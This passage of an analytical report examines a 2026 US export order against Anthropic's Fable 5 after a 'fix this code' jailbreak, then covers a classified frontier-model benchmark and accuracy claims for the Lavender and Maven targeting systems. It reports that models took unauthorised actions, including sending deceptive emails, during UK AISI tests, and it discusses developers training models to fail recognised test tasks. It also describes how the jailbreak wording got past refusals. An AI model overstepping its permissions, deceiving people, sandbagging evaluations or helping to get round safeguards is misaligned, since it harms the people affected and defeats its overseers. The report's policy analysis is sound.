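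The order relied on two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

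The law firm Mayer Brown found little precedent for using either power this way (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Mondaq). In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Fable 5's users send requests to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, but never receive the model. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked the power. And a rule about particular countries' intelligence services is an odd basis for restricting every foreigner. Mayer Brown did accept that the public record gave some support to the fear of foreign military use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

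### "Fix this code"

Amazon had not published its report when the order took effect. The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. She wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. Anthropic gave it to her, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

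Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and Fable 5 produced patches. The researchers turned the output into scripts that tested the patches, in several manual steps.

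A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could therefore use the same process to find weaknesses. For example, they could submit someone else's program and compare the repaired version with the original. A script that tests a patch can also resemble an attack, since an obvious test is to try the attack and check that it fails. Anthropic later disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

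Anthropic had at first described the flaws as "previously known" and minor. Moussouris's account suggests this was incomplete. A model might remember a published flaw from its training data, but it has to work out one that researchers just planted. The report was therefore somewhat better evidence of skill than Anthropic's first statement implied, though a planted flaw may still be easy to find.

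Moussouris thought that Fable 5 had done nothing wrong. Defenders need to repair code, understand why the repair matters and test that it works, and she argued that any block on this would make the model worse for them. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. By her account, the colleagues who signed had not read Amazon's paper, so their signatures are evidence about what other models could do, not about what Amazon found. The signers also wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model.

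### Giving weaker models the same tasks

Anthropic's main rebuttal was a test of capability gain, meaning how much the jailbreak gave an attacker beyond the tools already available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws. These included Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic named eight of these models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

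This is the same kind of counterfactual test that the oversight board applied to the NSA's phone records. If the results are right, attackers who copied Amazon's researchers could have done the same things with competitors' models, including Kimi, which comes from a company outside the United States. In that case, withdrawing Fable 5 would not have prevented the specific harm shown in the report.

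But Anthropic ran the comparison while its best product was off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It reported the results without the prompts, the number of attempts or the false alarms. A model that "could identify" a flaw might have done so every time or once in 50 tries. False alarms also matter, as they did in AISLE's tests of small models.

Outsiders could repeat the comparison if they had Amazon's code and prompts, since most of the models are sold to the public. The usual argument for secrecy is weak here because publishing the report would apparently have exposed few, if any, unrepaired flaws in software that people use. The flaws were either already public or in code that the researchers had written for the purpose, and Moussouris had published the wording that got past the safeguards. Amazon might have had other reasons to withhold the report.

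Even an independent repeat couldn't show how far ahead the best model is if every model passes the test. If a small model can reproduce the exploit, the exploit was easy, and we learn almost nothing about what Fable 5 would have done with a hard one. Anthropic showed that Amazon's researchers had not extracted anything special, but did not rule out that someone could do so by using the same technique on a harder target.

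Zvi Mowshowitz illustrates this objection with a bear in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a blog post that strongly criticised the order. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, the keeper should still worry that it got out. Mowshowitz thought this had not happened with Fable 5, and he proposed an experiment that could prove him wrong. Testers would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Without knowing where the flaw was, some testers would look for it using Fable 5 and the "fix this code" technique, and others would use the two weaker models. If the first group did better, that would show the jailbreak gave attackers a real advantage. Anthropic did not report running such an experiment, and the government appears to have published no results of its own.

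### Why officials acted first

David Sacks, who co-chaired the president's science and technology advisory council, gave the government's side in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote, so the government "reluctantly" issued the control. *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, also quotes Sacks accusing Anthropic of inconsistency. He said the company had promoted Mythos as a cyber weapon, and he could not see how a jailbreak that let people operate such a weapon was not "serious".

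Sacks and Anthropic defined "jailbreak" differently. Earlier that week, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied, in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Amazon's technique hardly met that standard, but Sacks thought it was enough that the technique got past the safeguards of a dangerous model. The dispute resembles the one over what counted as a Patriot "interception".

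There is a good argument for acting before anyone has proved harm. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, pointed out in *AISN #75* that Anthropic itself thought the model without safeguards too risky to release. If people could easily get round the safeguards, the same judgement would apply to Fable 5. Wrongly removing a model is also easier to reverse than wrongly leaving it available, because Anthropic could restore a model within a day, but nobody can take back stolen data. Suppose officials saw only a 5% chance that the technique worked on serious flaws. Removing the model would still have been right if the harm avoided in that case was more than 20 times the harm caused by the shutdown.

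This reasoning supports a short stop for a better test more than it supports an order with no end date and no stated condition for lifting it. The order also did serious harm, because Project Glasswing partners could no longer use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own software. Mowshowitz noted that it shut out UK AISI too, one of the few independent testers that might have checked the government's claim.

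The jailbreak also does not explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5. Amazon's technique bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited the risk by choosing who could use it. Other motives reported in the press fit better. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that officials suspected a China-linked group had obtained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group it was or how it had gained access, and Anthropic said that officials had not raised the issue in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

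According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. By then, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

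If these worries drove the decision, the public argument about "fix this code" was partly about the wrong issue. Officials might have had good evidence of Chinese access and good reasons to hide how they got it. But they publicly cited the jailbreak, so outsiders spent two weeks checking a claim that may not have been the most important one.

### A new classifier and a second-hand verdict

Anthropic said it worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It said that in the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The company did not say how many attempts it made or how much it varied the wording. If 1% of attempts got through at random, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If particular wordings always got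 through, an attacker would need to find only one. The figure also doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques.

The system sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws and reproduce the same exploit. If the comparison with weaker models is right, the new classifier removed almost no danger. Anthropic also admitted that the classifier flags harmless coding requests more often. Moussouris had predicted that no one could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model less useful to defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking the technique, if Anthropic's figure is accurate, but apparently right about the side effect. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of uses that it does not intend its classifiers to block, including repairing simple or already identified flaws.

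Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is the most favourable outside verdict, but CAISI does not seem to have stated it publicly itself. Officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations. Without CAISI's report, outsiders cannot tell whether "extraordinarily strong" was a measured result, a comparison with other companies' models or a polite remark. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, that also undermines the stated reason for the order.

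Lutnick's own statements, a letter and a post, are vaguer, and neither includes a test result. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, in which he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

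Lutnick's letter lifting the controls relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on later releases and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. An official could have accepted these terms whether they believed the jailbreak was trivial or grave, so the settlement isn't evidence for either view.

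### Scoring the jailbreak

Anthropic argued that the dispute had escalated partly because the industry had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the draft that Anthropic published, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures and add up the results. Amazon's technique would look roughly like this:

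| Measure | What it covers | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far it takes attackers beyond tools they already have | None, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | Several flaws, but no sign that it produced complete attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn it into an attack | A three-word request, then several manual steps |
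| Discoverability | How easily attackers can learn it | Very easy, since it became public in June |

Under the draft rules, scoring stops if the capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak gets CJS-0 however easy or well known it is. Anthropic's comparison would give Amazon's technique that rating. If assessors found even a small gain, the other three measures would count too, and the technique would get the maximum score for discoverability. The rating therefore depends heavily on whether there is any capability gain, which the developer judged in June using its own tests. The scale would have helped officials and Anthropic describe their disagreement more clearly, but settling it would still have required an experiment like the one Mowshowitz proposed.

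Assessors may raise a score but not lower it. They may raise it if, for example, no quick remedy exists. Moussouris thought this was true of "fix this code", although she considered the behaviour harmless. The ban on lowering scores protects against a developer arguing for a lower score after a serious finding has been scored, but a developer who wanted a low rating could still choose easy tasks for the comparison.

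A jailbreak's score can also fall over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could, but the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but the score can understate danger. If several companies sold equally powerful models with equally weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them could score zero even though attackers had more help than before.

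### The request to OpenAI

While the controls were still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners because of its advanced capabilities. OpenAI agreed and delayed the full public launch. On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced a release to partners whose names it had given the government. The company called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

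Because this was a request, the government did not have to cite a legal power or describe a specific danger. The press reports mention no jailbreak of GPT-5.6. The request came before the public launch, which avoided the disruption of taking away a model people already used. In mid-June an administration official had told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration first. Officials may have concluded that GPT-5.6 had reached that level, but they did not publish the threshold or the model's results against it.

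## The classified US test for frontier models

When the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, federal agencies were still building the test that would identify such models. President Trump had called for the test in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which he signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable 5 order. The test is classified. Officials have also withheld the rules for using it, although the order did not classify them, and have told the government's civilian testers to stop publishing results.

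### What Section 3 provides

An earlier draft, which Trump nearly signed in May, would have let the government study new models for 90 days before release, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Some companies wanted 14 days, as Gold and Holmes (2026) reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI*. Trump called off the signing on 21 May because he thought the order could become a "blocker" for American companies. Twelve days later he signed a version that allowed 30 days.

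Section 3(a) gives the job of building "a classified benchmarking process" to the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring many models, and this one covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". The three officials must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, is only one of the bodies they consult.

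The NSA's director has the final say, but it is unclear whether that covers only the threshold or also which models reach it. The order gives the director "such a determination" immediately after telling the agencies to determine the threshold, so on a literal reading the director sets the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes the phrase to mean that the director also decides whether a particular model has reached it. Section 3(b) mentions only that developers can work with "the Federal Government" to determine whether a model has reached the threshold.

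The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which lets officials decide who hears what. The order does not require the agencies to tell a developer the tasks, the threshold or the reasons for a decision, and it provides no appeal. Under its closing provisions, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A company that thought the NSA had scored its model wrongly could therefore sue only under some other law.

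Under Section 3(b), a developer can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also help choose "trusted partners", which get early access so that they can strengthen important computer systems. The 30-day period is counted back from the day the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which could be well before the public gets it. News reports usually describe it instead as the 30 days before public release.

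Under Section 3(c), none of this can be read as authority for a mandatory licence. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," the White House wrote on social media, PBS News reported. But Section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under Section 3. Ten days later they used export law against Fable 5, and a developer deciding whether to volunteer will remember that. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists how that episode affects companies' compliance as a question Congress might consider.

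The benchmark can support a claim that a model is capable but not that it is dangerous, because Section 3 does not require officials to estimate how many attackers would use the model or what they can already do with other tools. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Policymakers had expected to see it, because the order classified the benchmark but not the framework. The official replied that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

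The next day, White House staff met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to discuss it. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people familiar with such meetings, cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The state of the art also advances as better models appear, so a model released in December might not qualify even if an equally capable one did in August.

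Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch. During the review, companies would have to keep the model in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access to it. These requirements would close a gap in many earlier proposals, which covered what happens after a model's release but not what a company does with it beforehand.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those include the Chinese models that worry Washington most, although their developers probably would not have volunteered them for an NSA test. Smaller American companies that publish their models worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the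 Council on Foreign Relations wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology.

### Who can learn about a designation

If a company submits a new model and the NSA's director decides that it is a covered frontier model, the company will presumably learn this, since officials will want access and a discussion about partners. The company may also get the model's score, but Hickok points out that developers without security clearances may not be allowed to know it. Engineers who hear only that their model is covered can't tell whether it passed the threshold easily or by one task, or whether the testers made a mistake.

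A large rival that attended the August meeting knows the general rules but not the other company's result, so it can't check whether officials judged both companies by the same standard. A smaller rival may not know the rules either. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing to obtain the framework, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that companies left off the list of trusted partners can't find out why, and customers can't tell whether their suppliers are on it. In the same group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) adds that the administration has a history of using its regulatory powers to play companies off against each other. No public evidence shows that it has done so in these reviews, but even an honest official would find the suspicion hard to disprove.

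A member of Congress can ask for a briefing, but the order requires neither a briefing nor an unclassified summary for Congress. It also gives no role to GAO, which audited the Patriot and X-ray laser claims. A member who got a classified briefing could not normally repeat it in open debate. This is a practical problem because Congress has related decisions to make. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put oversight of the most advanced models in a civilian-led system. Congress also had to decide in autumn 2026 whether to extend the legal protections behind GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House had set up the clearinghouse under another part of the order without publishing its terms.

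Neither the company nor the government has to release the results of a review or even disclose that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A company with an awkward result could therefore say nothing. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". From this, the public knows that there was a review, but not how Astra scored, what the threshold was or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

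### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text of the framework, the terms for taking part, the names of participants and the legal basis, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. It filed the requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. When it had no records by 1 September, it sued and asked the court to set a deadline of 30 September. It argued that companies release new models every few weeks, so records that arrived on the usual timetable would describe reviews that were already over.

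The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages in September. Officials had blacked out nearly all of them, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved.

That month the two sides reached an agreement, but the administration later declined to produce the main documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The refusal came in a letter of 30 October from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records and would not release any part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site,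 summarises the letter and the accompanying index:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal or legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal or legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

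FOIA's national security exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified. This is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August. Perhaps the official spoke imprecisely, or someone classified the framework later, or a few passages in it reveal classified details such as the threshold. In that last case, the agencies must release whatever they can reasonably separate from those passages, but they say they can't separate anything. A judge in a FOIA case may read the seven pages in private to check. In the B-29 case, the Supreme Court discouraged judges from doing this with military secrets, and judges in FOIA cases also tend to defer to agencies on national security.

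The government offered only the draft executive order of 24 May as a record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The president did not sign that draft, so it can't authorise anything. A better legal analysis may exist, but the government has not pointed to one.

In the index, the messages to AI companies begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework and one day before the partial return of Mythos 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6. Officials appear to have been approving partners for "covered" models before they had finished the rules. They justified withholding the names by saying that the names came from confidential customer lists. If so, an organisation that was not already a customer of a leading AI company may have had little chance of selection.

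By 6 November, OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and released it, but Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. Protect Democracy had warned about this kind of delay.

### CAISI stops publishing

The government already had civilian testers at CAISI, which the Biden administration created in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and Lutnick renamed in June 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, CAISI's duties included leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that might threaten national security, such as hacking.

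CAISI published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Both are open-weight, so a university with enough computing power could download them, run comparable tests, and show if CAISI had exaggerated how far they lagged behind American models. Such tests would be only a partial check, because CAISI revealed little about its methods. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require it to publish anything about their models.

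About a week after Trump signed the order, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that officials had instructed CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, in the Hindustan Times). One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later refused Protect Democracy's request. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some in the administration were annoyed because they thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role.

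The agencies finished the framework by August, but the office had not resumed publishing in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April the White House forced out the office's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the office's parent institute has been acting director since. In autumn 2026 the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

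In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press reported in November that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Supporters think closer ties could bring the testers more influence and money. But Cairncross also helps run the review of new models, so his office would have authority over people whose findings might embarrass it, a problem similar to the one Roy Woodruff had with his director at Livermore.

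### The request to keep new models from UK AISI

Because CAISI was silent, outsiders had more reason to rely on UK AISI, which had published its results for Mythos Preview. In September Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them, according to enikos.gr's Greek account of Politico's reporting, *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A senior US official said the administration wanted to examine each model and protect American systems before companies shared the model with US partners.

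UK AISI has lost only some of its early access. Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5.1 available only to a group of American organisations, so UK AISI did not receive it, but Anthropic said it was working with the US government to include foreign partners. OpenAI let UK AISI test Astra before release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

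There is a reasonable argument for caution about where models are tested. During UK AISI's tests in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. But models have also attacked outside systems during American companies' own tests, so keeping a model in the United States doesn't solve the problem. Securing American networks first is a better reason for delay, and would justify a few weeks. If the delay lasts past the launch, customers will have to decide whether to trust a new model without UK AISI's findings, at a time when CAISSI isn't publishing any.

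### Should the benchmark be secret?

A benchmark works only if the models have not seen the answers. AI companies train their models on vast amounts of internet text, so a model may memorise any solution that appears there. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 hacking tasks, then memorises the solutions to 30 picked at random. It will now solve about 58 (the 30, plus 40% of the other 70) without having become any better at hacking.

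A developer that wanted to avoid review would have the opposite incentive, to train its model to fail the tasks it recognised. Keeping the tasks secret makes this harder, but under a voluntary framework the developer could more easily decline to submit the model.

Some tasks might also show attackers what to do, particularly tasks that use real, unpatched flaws. Hickok, who criticizes the order, accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

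These are strong arguments for hiding the tasks, but they apply much less to the threshold. Knowing that a model is covered if it solves 60% of the tasks wouldn't help anyone break into a computer. A developer might try to stop at 59%, but officials could also review models that come close.

If the threshold stays secret, outsiders can't contest it or notice when it changes. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction", but worried about how vaguely the government would decide which models qualify. Officials could lower the threshold for a company they disliked, or raise it for good technical reasons, and outsiders could not tell which had happened. In the dispute over the Patriot missile, by contrast, critics knew that the Army counted a diverted warhead as a success and could object to that definition.

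Chance also affects whether a model is covered. Suppose the test has 40 tasks and a model needs to solve 20 to be covered. A model that solves 45% of such tasks in the long run should fall short, but will reach 20 by luck nearly a third of the time. A developer that knew the number of tasks and its model's score could ask for a second run.

In a letter to Trump on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that it might have to withhold some parts. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left.

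The same approach would work for the benchmark. The NSA could keep the tasks secret but publish how many there are, what kinds of skill they test, how many attempts a model gets, what tools it may use and what the threshold is. For each covered model, it could give the score, the margin of error and the scores of models already on public sale. That comparison would help show how much a new model adds to what attackers already have. UK AISI has shown that some of this is possible by publishing figures for Mythos Preview that let readers judge the result without helping anyone attack a real company.

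But the officials who chose the threshold would also write the summary, and could leave out whatever weakened their case. Someone outside the NSA and the White House would have to see the tasks and the full results, and be free to publish a disagreement, as members of the oversight board were with the phone records. The order doesn't give anyone that job. CAISSI has the technical experience, but it couldn't do the job while it reports to the White House and publishes nothing.

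## Accuracy claims for AI target selection in Gaza and Iran

The NSA's benchmark covers only hacking, so even a published score would not measure how well an AI system helps an army choose what to bomb. Israel and the United States have both reportedly used such systems in war. Most public claims about them concern how many targets they produced and how quickly. Anonymous officers have also reported an accuracy of about 90% for an Israeli system called Lavender, but the Israeli military denies having a system of the kind they described.

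### Lavender and the 37,000 names

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* reports that the system marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Four of the six officers said the list reached as many as 37,000 people at one stage early in the war, according to the Guardian's report, which Ednews reprinted. That figure is not a count of the people the military attacked.

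Fortune (2024) relays that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 and that its training data included civil defence workers. Such a system learns what known members of a group have in common and looks for the same features in everyone else. If some of the examples are not fighters, it will learn to mark other people who resemble them. Officers must also choose the score at which a person goes on the list. A lower cut-off makes the list longer and usually adds people with weaker evidence against them.

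About two weeks into the war, the military approved automatic use of Lavender's lists. Intelligence staff had first checked a random sample by hand, which iSideWith's copy of the +972 article describes as several hundred targets. Ynetnews reported that they concluded the system was right 90% of the time. In the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one officer said he then spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male. This check would catch women marked by mistake, but not men marked by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

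The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The IDF and the officers directly contradict each other on whether software predicted who was a militant. Their accounts conflict less on the checks, because the IDF described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The IDF's statement gives no error rate of its own.

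Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This is a reason to doubt a high accuracy figure, but it does not provide a better one. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to scrutiny. Accounts from six officers are better evidence than an account from one, but all six spoke to the same journalist, and outsiders cannot examine the sample behind the 90% figure.

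### Ninety per cent of what?

Staff who check a sample of marked people are measuring precision, the share of those marked who belong on the list. If Lavender's precision was 90%, 3,700 of the 37,000 people it marked did not belong there.

A sample gives only an estimate of that share. If the staff checked 300 people and found 270 correctly marked, the usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 3.4 percentage points. The true precision could plausibly be from 86.6% to 93.4%, which would mean that between about 2,400 and 5,000 people were wrongly marked.

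That margin accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. If the checkers looked at the same intelligence that Lavender had used, they would probably have repeated some of its mistakes. They also had to decide what counted as correct. A man who left Hamas years ago, or who helped it without joining, could be a success under one definition and an error under another. The Patriot's success rate depended on definitions in a similar way. Lavender's 90% figure also doesn't cover relatives or neighbours who die when the military bombs the home of a correctly marked person.

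Checking only the people on the list also reveals nothing about fighters the system missed. For that, testers need its sensitivity, the share of all fighters that it flags. They also need its specificity, the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. Even if both are high, the list can consist mostly of mistakes. In an invented example, a screen with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity covers 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are fighters:

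| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Other people | 97,000 | 873,000 | 970,000 |
| Total | 124,000 | 876,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 27,000 of the 124,000 flagged people, or about 22%, are fighters. Non-fighters outnumber fighters by about 32 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. To reach 90% precision with the same sensitivity, the screen could wrongly flag only 3,000 of the 970,000 non-fighters, which requires a specificity of about 99.7%.

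Strictly, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. Here it is 90%, since the screen classifies 900,000 of the million people correctly. A screen that flagged nobody would be useless yet 97% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure when the people sought are rare.

The officers described a check on people Lavender had already marked, so their 90% is a claim about precision, and this example doesn't show that only 22% of the people on its list were fighters. Reporters do confuse precision with the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent people whom a test wrongly flags. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* says that Lavender had a "10% false positive rate". In the example, that rate would mean 97,000 innocent people were flagged, while a tenth of Lavender's reported list is 3,700 people.

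### Maven's speed in Operation Epic Fury

The American system, Maven, grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to train software to recognise people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and satellite images. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds, combines these detections with other intelligence on a single display for commanders and their staff.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, in a campaign the US called Operation Epic Fury. Maven by then included Anthropic's Claude, although hours earlier Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology in a dispute over its contract. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays a Washington Post report in which two people familiar with the planning said Maven and Claude had proposed hundreds of targets, given their coordinates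 and ranked them by importance. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the Post, and both companies declined to comment.

The reported volume of strikes is high. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) reports about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours and more than 2,000 targets hit in six days. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the total at 13,000 within a month. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

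The claims about speed are harder to assess. Republic World reports that Maven cut the time needed to deliver targeting information from 12 hours to under a minute, whereas one of the Post's sources described a change from weeks of preparation to decisions in almost real time, but these may be different tasks. Republic World also reports that 20 soldiers with Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although the 20 soldiers did it in exercises rather than in a war.

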